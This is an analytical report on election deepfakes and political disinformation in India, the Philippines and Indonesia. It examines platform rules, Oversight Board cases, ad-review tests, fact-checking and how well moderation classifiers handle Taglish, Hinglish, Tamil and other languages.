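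The main danger is that platforms will remove lawful posts. Three hours may be too little time to find someone who reads Assamese and knows the local politics. Deleting first is safer for the company, because it may lose its immunity if it keeps an unlawful post, whereas a wrongly deleted joke is the author's loss.

Governments can also order the removal of posts that mock them. In February 2025, a year before the new limit required platforms to obey such orders within hours, India's central government blocked the website of Vikatan, a Tamil magazine, after it published a cartoon of Narendra Modi in chains beside Donald Trump. Weeks later, in March, the Madras High Court ordered the government to restore the site, on condition that the magazine temporarily remove the cartoon. In West Bengal, which an opposition party governed at the time, police also threatened the user who posted the dancing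 video of Mamata Banerjee.

In the Philippines, Comelec's task force filed a cybercrime complaint during the 2025 campaign against Jeryll Respicio, a lawyer running for vice mayor of a small town, who claimed in videos that hidden programs could override the voting machines. Respicio said the commission was punishing him for exposing a serious weakness, according to GMA News' *Comelec files cybercrime complaint vs Isabela vice mayoral bet*. Garcia called the claim "very dangerous" and said Respicio had misunderstood the process. He explained that the machines print each precinct's results before sending them, so everyone knows the count before a hacker could change it. Voters could check that explanation, but Garcia also said the task force would seek Respicio's disqualification, disbarment and loss of his professional licence, which could discourage someone who had found a real fault from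 reporting it.

In June 2026 Comelec warned that people who spread false posts about a postponement of the village elections could go to prison, the Daily Tribune reported. The posts were false at the time, but Congress postponed the elections three months later. A platform working to a three-hour limit might not have distinguished a voter's correct prediction of the postponement from a false announcement.

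A deadline also has no effect on posts that officials choose to ignore. The BJP ran both the state and national governments when its "Assam without BJP" video appeared, and the video stayed online for about three weeks, until after the Supreme Court intervened.

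## What did the platforms promise, and what did they do?

Platforms handle most political posts under their own rules, without an order from a court or ministry. Those rules covered many of the fakes in these elections, but platforms enforced them weakly, especially for video and audio on Meta's platforms, where an AI label usually depends on the uploader disclosing the use of AI.

### The written rules

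| Company | Realistic AI content | Deceptive media | Political advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Users must disclose AI-made or altered video and audio | Removes false voting information and claims likely to cause imminent physical harm; may label other fakes | Allowed from verified advertisers |
| TikTok | Creators must label images, audio and video | Bans AI content that misleads about real events | Banned |
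| YouTube | Uploaders must disclose AI-made or altered material | Removes manipulated media that risks serious harm | Allowed in India from verified advertisers |
| X | Stops paying users who post fake AI war videos | May label or remove fakes likely to cause harm | Allowed in some countries |

TikTok has the broadest written ban. Its *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* prohibits AI material that shows fake authoritative sources, or that falsely shows public figures endorsing someone or being endorsed. Read literally, this would cover both the Suharto video and the fake showing the Philippine president's wife advertising Duterte's candidates. X's payment rule is much narrower and would not cover a fake about an election. Tress reports in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant* that X introduced the rule after finding dozens of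 accounts spreading fake videos of the war in Iran.

All four companies also prohibit networks of fake accounts. These rules concern how accounts behave, so a paid commenting network breaks them even if all its comments are true.

TikTok has tried to rely less on creators' honesty. In 2024 it adopted Content Credentials, metadata that records how a file was made and edited. TikTok and Adobe, the software company that promotes the system, told Fortune (2024) that it would not identify all AI content, because people also upload files made with tools that don't use it. In July 2026 TikTok said it was joining the steering committee of C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, and would test better detection of accounts that post AI spam on sensitive topics, according to Biometric Update.

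### From upload to removal

Facebook's procedure is the best documented because Meta has had to explain it to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its broader recommendations.

Facebook's software checks uploaded pictures for metadata left by an AI generator and labels those that have it "AI Info". This automatic labelling works only for still images. Video and audio clips get the label if the uploader discloses the use of AI. Users who fail to disclose may face penalties, but Meta told the Oversight Board that it penalizes only repeated failures that reach its specialist staff.

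Facebook uses classifiers, programs that assign content to a category, to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, Facebook removes the post. If it is slightly lower, Facebook may demote the post, which means showing it further down in people's feeds. A separate classifier looks for possible misinformation and sends it to a queue for outside fact-checkers. Some posts also lose reach while they wait, depending on which system flagged them and on the country and language.

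The fact-checkers choose which posts to examine. According to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, a post leaves their queue after seven days if none of them has picked it, because most views come in the first few days. A rating of "False", "Altered" or "Partly False" can reduce a post's reach and bar it from advertising. Meta's software then looks for copies and gives them the same rating.

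Meta's fact-checking programme has two exemptions that matter for elections. Fact-checkers may not rate the opinions and speech of politicians, and Meta has counted parties as politicians. The BJP's own AI videos in Assam were therefore probably outside the programme, although Meta's hate speech rules still applied to them. Fact-checkers also can't rate a post as fake if it carries one of Meta's AI labels, though they can rate a separate false claim in it.

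Meta also has two stronger labels, "High-Risk" for altered media and "High-Risk AI" for media altered or made with AI. Only its internal policy teams can apply them, and only to realistic material that creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Neither label reduces a post's reach, but a user who tries to share the post sees a warning first.

### A Serbian crowd chants for Duterte

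A few days after Rodrigo Duterte's arrest in March 2025, a Facebook user posted an eight-second video of a crowd carrying signs and a Serbian flag. The footage appears to come from an anti-corruption protest in Serbia. Someone had turned it into a shallowfake by adding the text "Netherland", repeated chants of "Duterte!" and the patriotic Tagalog song "Bayan Ko", known from the protests against the elder Marcos.

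Facebook's classifier flagged the post as possible misinformation and put it in the fact-checking queue. Facebook also temporarily demoted it for users outside the United States, including in the Philippines. The post still received about 100,000 views and hundreds of shares. Estimating how many views the demotion prevented would require knowing how long it lasted.

No fact-checker rated the post, which added chants and a song to foreign footage, although all three of Meta's Philippine partners had rated similar videos false. Their ratings did not carry over because Meta's software copies a rating only to identical or nearly identical material. The debunked versions had the chants but not the song, and some had different captions.

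A user then reported another person's repost of the video. Meta closed the report without action, and a human reviewer left the repost up on appeal. The user took the case to the Board, which agreed in November 2025 that the repost should stay up. Meta removes political falsehoods only if they concern matters such as voting dates, polling places or who may stand for office, and the video concerned none of these.

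But the Board ruled that Meta should have given the video a "High-Risk" label. Meta said it had not done so because nobody had referred the post to its internal teams at the time, and because the midterm elections were two months away, which left time for others to correct it. By the time the Board selected the case, Meta considered the post too old to need a label. The Board replied that the arrest of a former president was itself a critical event. It also said Meta should have marked the post as urgent and listed the arrest as a "Trending Event", which gives fact-checkers a separate view of related posts.

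The Board was less certain about how to handle copies. It considered this version nearly identical to the debunked ones, but accepted that current software might be unable to judge such cases at scale. If Meta ignored differences in sound, it might put a "False" label on a video that used the same footage to expose the fake. The Board therefore recommended putting posts that resemble debunked material in a separate queue for people to judge. It also asked Meta to explain its labels publicly.

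In *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025, updated February 2026), Meta described both recommendations as work it already does. It said fact-checkers already have a tool that shows them posts making similar claims. It refused to change its public wording but promised its staff more guidance on what counts as a matter of "public importance".

The reply about the tool is hard to assess. The fact-checkers who spoke to the Board complained mainly that they lacked people and time, and a better list of suspect posts provides neither. The Board believed that a label would have slowed the video's spread, but it cited no test of how many people decide not to share a post after seeing the warning. That belief warrants some caution, because Ay Grabe's video of AI-generated students carried Meta's AI label and two of Sara Duterte's allies shared it anyway.

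### A war report from a Philippine page

The second case did involve AI. On June 15, 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted a video of ruined buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of the Israeli city of Haifa. The user who posted it was in the Philippines, and the post drew more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

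Meta had received several warnings about the post, according to the Oversight Board's full decision. Six users reported it nine times, and commenters pointed out that it was AI-generated. The news agency AFP, one of Meta's fact-checking partners, had debunked what looked like the same video from TikTok. A classifier sent the post to the fact-checking queue on the day it appeared, but nobody rated it. Meta's systems also did not pass the users' reports to a human reviewer.

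Meta had already listed this war as a Trending Event and activated its crisis protocol. The Board had criticised Meta for not listing Duterte's arrest. The Haifa case shows that listing an event does not ensure that someone checks a particular post. Fact-checkers still had more in their queue than they could review.

In March 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave the post without a "High-Risk AI" label, but by then the post was gone. Meta had investigated the page after the Board asked who ran it, and had disabled three administrators' accounts. One misrepresented its owner's identity, one belonged to someone whose other account Meta had already disabled, and one had been used to increase engagement by deceptive methods. The page had 161,000 followers and had been eligible to earn money through Stars, Facebook's system for paying creators.

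The Board said that a labelling system that relied so heavily on users' honesty could not cope with the amount of AI video. It asked Meta to write a separate rulebook for AI content, apply its stronger labels far more often and attach provenance metadata to everything made with its own AI tools. A study it cited found that only some of the pictures and videos from those tools carried this metadata and were properly labelled. Meta's difficulty is partly technical, since many generators attach no metadata and users can easily remove it. But several people had reported the Haifa video to Meta, so inadequate detection software was not the only problem.

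### Nineteen videos without a label

In India, new rules also required these labels. The Quint searched social media by keyword and identified 19 AI-generated videos about the 2026 state elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu that circulated between January and April. Neither the people who posted the videos nor the platforms had labelled any of them.

Examples included an altered scene of Mamata Banerjee telling an official that "the situation is going out of hand", mixed with footage of security convoys. Another showed Rahul Gandhi on an aircraft, with a caption saying he was going abroad to conspire against India. Others were jokes, such as a dance contest between Assam's chief minister and a rival.

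The 19 videos show that unlabelled AI content was easy to find, but not how common it was. The Quint's keywords determined what it found, and it did not report how many labelled videos the same search would have produced. Bellingcat did find five labelled videos on Congress's Assam accounts, and BOOM saw labels on many AI videos from pages that leaned towards the party. Some of The Quint's examples also predate India's labelling rule, which took effect on February 20, though Meta's own disclosure rule had applied since 2024.

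### Twelve million removals in Indonesia

Platforms often respond to criticism by citing how many posts they have removed. In March 2024, Indonesia's communications minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, announced that since July 17, 2023, TikTok had removed 10.8 million posts and Google, which owns YouTube, had removed about two million. He said the companies had acted voluntarily, according to the BenarNews article *Tech giants removed 12M posts spreading disinformation on Indonesian election*.

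The totals show that the two companies were removing very large amounts of material, but not how much of it was about the election, how much was AI-generated, or how many people saw it before it was removed. The minister didn't break the totals down by type of content or estimate how much the companies missed. The totals also don't distinguish many copies of one clip from many different lies.

His ministry identified only 3,235 posts as hoaxes and had platforms remove 1,923 of them. The other 1,312 stayed up with a warning because officials did not consider them harmful. TikTok's total is more than 3,000 times the ministry's, so the two must have counted very different things. The companies may have included spam, copies or posts that had nothing to do with politics. Neither set of numbers measures how much disinformation Indonesians saw.

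Budi also said that buzzers were responsible for almost 92% of "misinformation chatter", but BenarNews reports no method behind that figure. Calculating it would require knowing which accounts were paid, and buzzers do not usually disclose that.

### Advertisements that should have failed

Platforms review ads before showing them, so researchers can test enforcement by submitting ads that break the rules and withdrawing them before they run. The activist groups Global Witness and Access Now did this during India's 2024 election. They submitted 48 ads containing election disinformation to YouTube in English, Hindi and Telugu, and YouTube approved all of them. Google replied that none had run and that it had further checks after the first approval.

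The campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 ads with AI-manipulated images to Meta. The ads were in English and four Indian languages, and some called for violence against Muslims. Meta approved 14, then three more after small changes, and rejected five. Meta responded that political advertisers must complete an authorisation process and that it removes content that breaks its rules, whether or not AI made it.

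As Google pointed out, these tests can't show whether a later check would have caught the ads, because the activists withdrew them. But the first check was supposed to stop this kind of material, and it approved every ad in one test and most in the other.

Global Witness ran a similar test in Ireland before the European elections of June 2024. Its ads told people they could vote online or by text, gave a false voting age and incited force against immigrant voters. The group gave TikTok 48 hours to review the ads, twice as long as TikTok says most reviews take (Global Witness, *TikTok performed worst in new test of social media platforms’ ability*). TikTok should have rejected the ads both for their content and because it bans paid political advertising. These tests are now more than two years old, and the companies' review software may have changed considerably since.

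Rule-breaking political ads ran on Facebook before Assam's 2026 election. *Assam Polls Ad Spend* (Rizwan, 2026) used Meta's public library of political ads to examine spending on Facebook from March 8 to April 6, the month before voting. The BJP's state page spent nearly 30 million rupees and Congress's more than 8.9 million. Rizwan also found "shadow" pages that ran political messages without clearly disclosing their political links.

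Some of these pages looked like local newspapers. Dibrugarh Times and Guwahati Times published street interviews and reports that favoured one side, including some that presented land disputes as conflicts between religious communities. A page called Poll of People, created in January, claimed to measure public opinion but asked questions such as whether the BJP government was "one of the most corrupt". It gained over 72,000 followers in three months and spent close to 300,000 rupees in the third month. Other pages posed as politicians' fan clubs.

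Four meme pages in a network called Brahmaputra Bulletin mostly favoured the BJP. One AI video from these pages showed Gaurav Gogoi in a skull cap. The four pages each spent between 30,000 and 35,000 rupees, while pages that leaned towards Congress each spent between 7,000 and 87,000 rupees.

Poll of People spent only about 1% as much as the BJP's official page, and the four meme pages together spent less than 0.5% as much. But ad spending does not measure how many people a page reaches for free, and a voter may believe a supposed local newspaper more readily than a party. Rizwan could see in Meta's ad library how much each page had spent, but not always whose interests the page served.

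BOOM, which published Rizwan's article, reported several of the AI videos to Meta. By April 16, a week after voting took place on April 9, the ads had stopped running, but anyone could still watch the videos on the pages. Many had no AI label, and some portrayed minorities with hateful stereotypes.

### Fake accounts

Removing a network of fake accounts damages an influence operation more than removing a post, because the operator loses all the accounts at once. Rules about behaviour also let moderators act without deciding whether a comment is true, but they do not stop the operator from starting again. OpenAI banned some operators from using its writing tool, but it was up to the platforms to deal with their social media accounts.

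In the cases described so far, the companies often acted after someone else had found the accounts. Meta removed ten or more InfinitUs profiles when Reuters reported them, and investigated the Haifa page when the Board asked about it. These cases probably make the companies look less active than they were, because journalists write about the networks they find and rarely hear about accounts that a platform blocks at registration.

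Meta finds some networks on its own. In May 2024 it reported removing one from China that targeted Sikhs in India and several other countries. The network had 37 Facebook accounts, 13 pages, five groups and nine Instagram accounts, and Meta said it caught them before they built a real audience.

### Fewer professional fact-checkers?

Much of Meta's system depends on outside organisations. Its partners in the Philippines are AFP, Rappler and VERA Files, GMA News reported in January 2025, when Meta announced that it was ending professional fact-checking in the United States. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said American fact-checkers had been "too politically biased". The Philippine programme continued. Tordesillas (2025), writing on VERA Files' own site, reported that Meta had told the organisation that VERA Files' 2025 contract had not changed.

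The long-term future of Meta's professional fact-checking program is less secure. On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes, which replaced the program in the United States, in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta hopes these user-written notes will end the need for professional fact-checking there. The test did not include the Philippines, Indonesia or India. The Oversight Board objected that notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, so removing them could weaken the notes too.

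A Community Note becomes public only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for one party's supporters to control the system, but it also keeps many notes from appearing. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, examined Meta's American figures. In a year and a half, more than 1.4 million contributors produced over 50,000 published notes across Facebook, Instagram and Threads, about one for every 28 contributors and around 90 a day. Meta also said that more than 200 million Americans saw a note in July. Some notes therefore reach large audiences, but the figure doesn't measure whether notes appear on the posts that most need them.

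Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes covered just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking outlet had debunked. The requirement for agreement could be a serious obstacle in the Philippines, where a note on a Duterte video might need approval from both sides of the feud. Professional fact-checking has its own bottleneck, as the Serbian video showed, and Community Notes could let more people help. The two methods could work side by side, as the Board recommended.

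TikTok also pays more than a dozen fact-checking organisations, including AFP, but said in 2025 that better technology would let it cut moderation jobs. Other funding has become scarcer too. According to VERA Files, the sudden end of a programme run by USAID, the American aid agency, hurt fact-checkers around the world. The Philippines may therefore have fewer fact-checkers for its 2028 presidential election.

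None of these systems works in private WhatsApp chats, because the company cannot read the messages. It can ban accounts that send messages in bulk or that many people report, but this doesn't catch someone who forwards a fake to their family. In India, Meta supported a tip line where people could send suspected deepfakes in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu for the Deepfakes Analysis Unit to examine. The tip line relies on people already having doubts about a clip.

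### A tool for the people in the fakes

The newest measures help politicians find fakes of themselves. On November 20, 2026, TikTok announced that it was gradually launching a "likeness detection tool" worldwide for politicians and accounts with many followers. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reports that TikTok presented it as protection for a series of European elections in 2027. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) explains that users first prove their identity to an outside company. TikTok then notifies them of possible AI-generated material that shows them, which they can report to its moderators.

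YouTube had opened a similar tool to a test group of officials, candidates and journalists in March, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The tool compares videos with a picture of the participant's face. YouTube warns in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that "detection does not guarantee removal", because it also protects parody and satire, including of world leaders. The tool sometimes finds genuine footage of the participant too, which YouTube will not remove under its privacy rules. That should make it harder for politicians to use the tool against embarrassing but real recordings, if YouTube can tell them from fakes.

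Within hours, such a tool might have found the video that supposedly showed Marcos taking drugs, although his government already knew about it. It is less likely to help with the false order to the armed forces, because that clip used his voice over pictures of the South China Sea. It could not have helped with the invented students, because they were not based on real people who could enrol. Indian politicians cannot use TikTok's version in India, where the app is banned.

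TikTok also released a free public checker for pictures, recordings and videos. It reads only the hidden watermarks and metadata from editing tools made by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, including CapCut and Pippit, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), a Ukrainian report. The checker might have recognised the invented presenter who supported Apollo Quiboloy, because that video was made with Pippit, but not the students, who were generated with Google's Veo.

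## How well does moderation work in Taglish, Hinglish and regional languages?

Platforms rely on text classifiers to find insults and threats in comments, which tools that search for a politician's face can't detect. Most of these classifiers do worse in Philippine, Indonesian and Indian languages than in English. The best large models have narrowed the gap, but researchers have mostly tested them on one language at a time, and many people in these countries mix languages when they write. *Batayan* (2025), a set of Filipino tests for language models, cites the view that Taglish is the Philippines' real common language.

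### One Taglish post, step by step

A Filipino might comment on a news story, "Ang plastic ni Mayor. Nag-promise siya, tapos wala." This invented comment means "The mayor is such a hypocrite. He made a promise, and then nothing." In Tagalog slang, "plastic" means two-faced. The prefix "nag-" turns the English verb "promise" into a Tagalog one, for an action already begun or completed. The comment is rude but ordinary criticism of a politician, so a platform should leave it up.

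A typical moderation system first identifies a post's language so that it can choose a suitable classifier. If an eight-word Taglish post has three English words, one of them with a Tagalog prefix, a program that must choose a single language could pick English and pass the post to a classifier that doesn't cover the other five words. The program could instead estimate how much of the text is in each language, as a model in *TweetTaglish* (2022) does, using a collection of more than 20,000 examples of mixed text.

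The system then splits the post into tokens, short pieces of text that the classifier represents as numbers. "Nag-promise" might become "nag", a hyphen and "promise". This split works well for a model trained on plenty of Tagalog, but a model trained mainly on English has learned "nag" as a word for pestering someone. Less common Tagalog words may break into fragments that the English-trained model has learned very little about.

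Next, the classifier scores the post, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to break a rule. If it treats "plastic" as the material, it will miss the insult. This does no harm here, but the classifier would also miss the same insult aimed at a whole ethnic group, which might break a hate speech rule. A classifier that has learned the slang can wrongly flag the comment about the mayor.

The company decides which scores lead to removal and which lead to human review. Suppose it removes posts that score above 0.9 and has people review those between 0.5 and 0.9. If the classifier is weak in Tagalog and gives a hateful post only 0.3, nobody reviews it. A lower threshold would catch that post, along with more harmless ones. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Two of them worked best with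 a threshold of about 0.1, although developers usually set it at 0.5.

The same study found that classifiers often scored ambiguous material near 0 or 1 instead of in the middle. If a platform's classifier does this, its reviewers may never see the posts that most need local judgement.

A reviewer who speaks Tagalog would understand the comment about the mayor immediately. Someone reading an automatic translation might see "The mayor is plastic" and have to guess. (None of these steps would have done much about Operation High Five's Taglish comments, because the main problem was the fake accounts, not the wording.)

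### Hindi in Roman letters, and insults that need context

Identifying the language is harder in Hinglish because a word's alphabet doesn't reliably show which language it belongs to. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a collection of Hinglish text, includes a sentence about going to work with the Hindi words in Roman letters and the English words "office" and "traffic" in Devanagari, the Hindi script. *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021) gives a hateful example that begins "main aise logo se". In Hindi, "main" means "I" and "logo" means "people", but a program could mistake both for English words. Another example contains "nafrat", the Hindi word for hatred. Annotators marked it as normal speech because it only talks about hatred, so a filter that searched for the word would wrongly flag it.

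In Assam, the meaning of "Miya" can depend on who uses it. In much of South Asia it is a polite way to address a Muslim man, but many people in Assam use it as an insult for Muslims of Bengali origin. Some poets from that community have adopted the word with pride, so a platform that deleted every post containing it would delete theirs too.

Indonesian political slang uses many animal names. For years, supporters of Joko Widodo and Prabowo Subianto called each other "cebong" (tadpole) and "kampret" (a kind of small bat), which are also ordinary words for the animals. "Kadrun", short for "desert lizard", is harder to judge. It mocks people as Arab-influenced Islamists, so a moderator has to decide whether the writer is attacking a political opinion or a religion. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on hate speech in Indonesian, Tagalog and other languages,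 and reported that the models struggled with local slang.

### What classifiers learn from election tweets

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. In the Philippines, a common source is a set of 10,000 tweets from the 2016 presidential election, each labelled "hate" or "non-hate". *Improving Large-scale Language Models and Resources for Filipino* (2021) used it as a test. The sample tweet on the dataset's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, calls candidate Mar Roxas's camp a "yellow cult", after his party's colour. The tweet is labelled 1, which normally means hate in a two-label dataset like this one.

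Ng and colleagues define hate speech more narrowly, as abuse of people for belonging to a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnicity. A political party is not a protected group, so a classifier trained on tweets like the one about Roxas may flag ordinary attacks on politicians and their supporters.

In *roberta-tagalog-base-philippine-elections-2016-2022-hate-speech*, Castro, Dizon and colleagues (2023) added tweets from the 2022 election to an existing set and trained a hate-speech classifier on both. It labelled 87.8% of the test tweets correctly. It caught 90.8% of the hateful tweets (its recall), and 85.6% of the tweets it flagged were hateful (its precision). These figures imply that about half the test tweets were hateful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones.

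That error rate would be a serious problem in an ordinary feed. If 100 of every 10,000 posts were hateful, the classifier would catch 91 of them and also flag about 1,500 harmless posts, so roughly 94% of its flags would be wrong. A platform could raise the threshold to reduce false flags, but it would miss more hateful posts.

For Hinglish, *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) uses 14,000 training tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral, from an international competition in 2020, but only 4,567 tweets labelled for hate speech. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language data, lists hate speech collections in Assamese and Bengali, and others on caste and elections, so companies can find at least some labelled examples in smaller languages. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 AI experts about moderation in Tamil and three other languages.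 They found that the problems include not only scarce data but also how companies label it and then train and use their systems.

A modest amount of training data can greatly improve or worsen a model's performance. Ng and colleagues gave several models extra training on social media posts, including 5,000 of the Philippine election tweets. Sea-Lion, a model built for Southeast Asia, rose from 58 to 74 out of 100 in Tagalog, but another model, Ministral, fell from 67 to 56 in Indonesian. Only 29% of the Indonesian training posts were hateful, compared with half of the Tagalog ones, and Ng and colleagues think this imbalance was a likely cause of the drop.

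*Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) reports that a small model trained to recognise sarcasm in Hinglish did so with 84% accuracy, beating four larger models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The larger models were given only instructions and at most a few examples, so the result mainly shows the value of training for the task. Sarcasm matters for moderation because a classifier that takes ironic political jokes literally can flag a harmless one or miss an abusive one.

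### The same questions in English and in local languages

To compare languages fairly, Tasawong and colleagues gave systems the same 600 chatbot requests, some harmful and some not, in each language. Fluent speakers corrected machine translations of the English originals into seven languages, including Tagalog, Indonesian and Tamil. The scores below measure how well each system ranks harmful requests above harmless ones across all thresholds, where 100 is perfect.

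| System | English | Average of seven Southeast Asian languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a large general model | 94.9 | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B, a safety classifier | 93.9 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 5.5 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 6.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 9.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B, a very small classifier | 91.3 | 75.8 | 15.5 |

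The average drop across all the systems tested was 5.7 points. GPT-4o dropped much less than OpenAI's moderation service, so a company could narrow the gap by using a larger model, at a higher cost per post. The tests used requests to chatbots, in which people usually state plainly what they want. Comments on Facebook are shorter and depend more on the conversation around them.

Missing local knowledge was a bigger problem than language. The systems scored about 36 points lower on requests involving local taboos than on general ones, and the drop was about as large in English as in the local languages. Part of the drop probably comes from the measure, which falls when harmful items are rarer, as they seem to have been in this set. But scores were low even in English, so translating a post would not make up for a classifier's lack of local knowledge.

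Ng and colleagues tested hate speech more directly. They started from the same 655 English sentence patterns and had native speakers translate or correct them for each language. The table gives some of their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. (The Tamil sentences come from an earlier, related set made for Singapore.)

| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
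| Google Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 65.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |

The choice of model mattered more than the language. In Tagalog, o3 scored 23 points higher than the small Llama model, while o3's scores in Tagalog and Indonesian differed by about six points. All the models in both tables are older than the leading ones of December 2026, so the best current systems probably do better.

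On a second set of sentences, written by an AI model in a more casual style, o3's Tagalog score fell to 74.8. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels only about 80% of the time, so even a perfect classifier would have seemed to make many mistakes. The lower score therefore may not mean that even a strong model struggles with real slang.

None of these scores is for Taglish. Ng and colleagues suggest that code-switching helps explain the low Tagalog results, but they deliberately kept most of their sentences in one language and left mixed ones for future work. Taglish could be easier than pure Tagalog for a model that knows English well. A thesis at Ateneo de Manila University, *Development of a Bilingual Hate Speech Detection System Using Filipino Reddit Texts*, used how often a post switched languages as one clue to whether it was hateful. That may improve accuracy,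 but it could lead a system to treat people differently because of how they mix languages.

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) compares Hinglish directly with English and Hindi, though on factual questions rather than moderation. Singh put matched questions to three small open models, and all three made up substantially more answers in Hindi and Hinglish than in English. Singh also trained simple detectors to recognise false answers from the models' internal activity. Detectors trained on a single language still worked well on Hinglish, especially those trained on Hindi. False answers therefore remained detectable when the two languages were mixed, and the models' main weakness may be in Hindi itself.

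Training on local material can shrink the gap further. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had AI models write and label 870,000 examples per language about food, festivals, politics and other local subjects. The scores of the largest resulting classifier varied by less than one point between Southeast Asian languages. It scored 79.5 overall for judging requests, against 75.1 for the best existing rival, but still made plenty of mistakes.

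None of these Southeast Asian tests included Javanese, Sundanese or Cebuano, the main language of the Dutertes' home region. *Leveraging Machine Learning Models in Developing a Web-Based Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, by Pacaldo and Matias, reports that one classifier reached 97% accuracy in Cebuano, 96% in English and 73% in Tagalog. This is weak evidence that Cebuano is easy to moderate, because one of the study's three Cebuano collections, with 14,757 items, came from the Bible. If those verses were mostly examples of harmless text, the classifier could have scored well by telling scripture from Facebook comments. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent.

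### Harmless posts that look harmful

The models that Ng and colleagues tested did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate in order to condemn it. These contain the same words as real hate speech, and the models often labelled them hateful. Extra training helped, but several models still did worse than chance. The models also did poorly on sentences that negate a hateful statement.

Tamil speakers describe the same problem on social media. For *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, Bhatia and Elswah (2025) surveyed 147 frequent users in India and Sri Lanka and interviewed 17 people, including moderators and company staff. A journalist told them that platforms ignored reports of death threats and caste slurs against her in Tamil, but removed the screenshots she posted to show the abuse.

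Some removals concerned Sri Lanka's civil war, which ended in 2009 with the defeat of the Tamil Tigers, an armed group that many governments list as terrorist. Platforms apparently applied a rule against praising terrorists to posts by historians and mourners. Interviewees said platforms took down old newspaper cuttings that mentioned the group, and even pictures of shopfronts with the name Prabhakaran, a common name that the group's leader also had. A platform also removed a photograph of people holding gloriosa lilies, a flower associated with Tamil nationalism.

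About 57% of those surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. Of those 83 people, 55 thought the aim was to silence their opinion and 12 accepted that they had broken the rules. Only one blamed a failure to understand their language. Users were guessing, because companies rarely explain these decisions, but their answers are a reason not to attribute every bad removal to software that handles Tamil poorly. Governments also ask platforms to remove posts, and company staff told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms often comply without telling the user why.

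The same people also complained that platforms remove too little. Some 82% were concerned about hate speech, and 63% of those who had reported a post said it didn't help and the post stayed up. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) found both complaints among speakers of Tamil, Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili and Quechua, the four languages they compared in *Content Moderation in the Global South*. Changing the threshold for removal cannot resolve both complaints, because it reduces one kind of mistake by increasing the other. Only better classifiers or better-informed reviewers can reduce both.

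Nobody has published a reliable rate of wrongful removals for Tagalog, Assamese or Tamil. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) show how researchers could estimate one. They collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and asked ten Arabic speakers to judge each against Facebook's rules. They found a clear gap between how the speakers understood the rules and how Facebook applied them.

### Who reads a Tamil post?

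Human reviewers get the posts that software can't decide on, which are often the most complex and distressing, according to *Inside content moderation* (2025) from HIIG, a Berlin research institute. Local knowledge should therefore matter most at this stage, but large American companies often don't use it.

Staff at these companies told Bhatia and Elswah that the companies hire reviewers mainly to work in English. A system may translate a Tamil post automatically, without showing the reviewer which language it was written in. One policy lead said the built-in translators were known "not to work well in regional languages at all". Even companies that employ Tamil speakers do not always give them Tamil posts, because they assign work at random. A post from South Asia can go to a reviewer in Europe or Africa. The companies say random assignment keeps decisions consistent around the world.

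CDT found a similar arrangement in East Africa, where Meta had Kiswahili speakers review English posts from other parts of the world (Center for Democracy & Technology (2024)). TikTok adapted how it enforced some of its rules to the region. Consistent enforcement is a reasonable aim, but it requires good translations, because reviewers who read a poor one apply the rules to something the user did not write. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, an experiment with Chinese posts, found that people judged a post's harmfulness differently when they saw a machine translation into English.

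Dialects also make Tamil harder to moderate. Most of the training data comes from Indian Tamil, which differs from Sri Lankan Tamil, and spoken Tamil differs from the formal written language. Some smaller online forums and Indian companies hired Tamil speakers and let them help adapt the rules. Indian companies said reviewers and software for each language are expensive.

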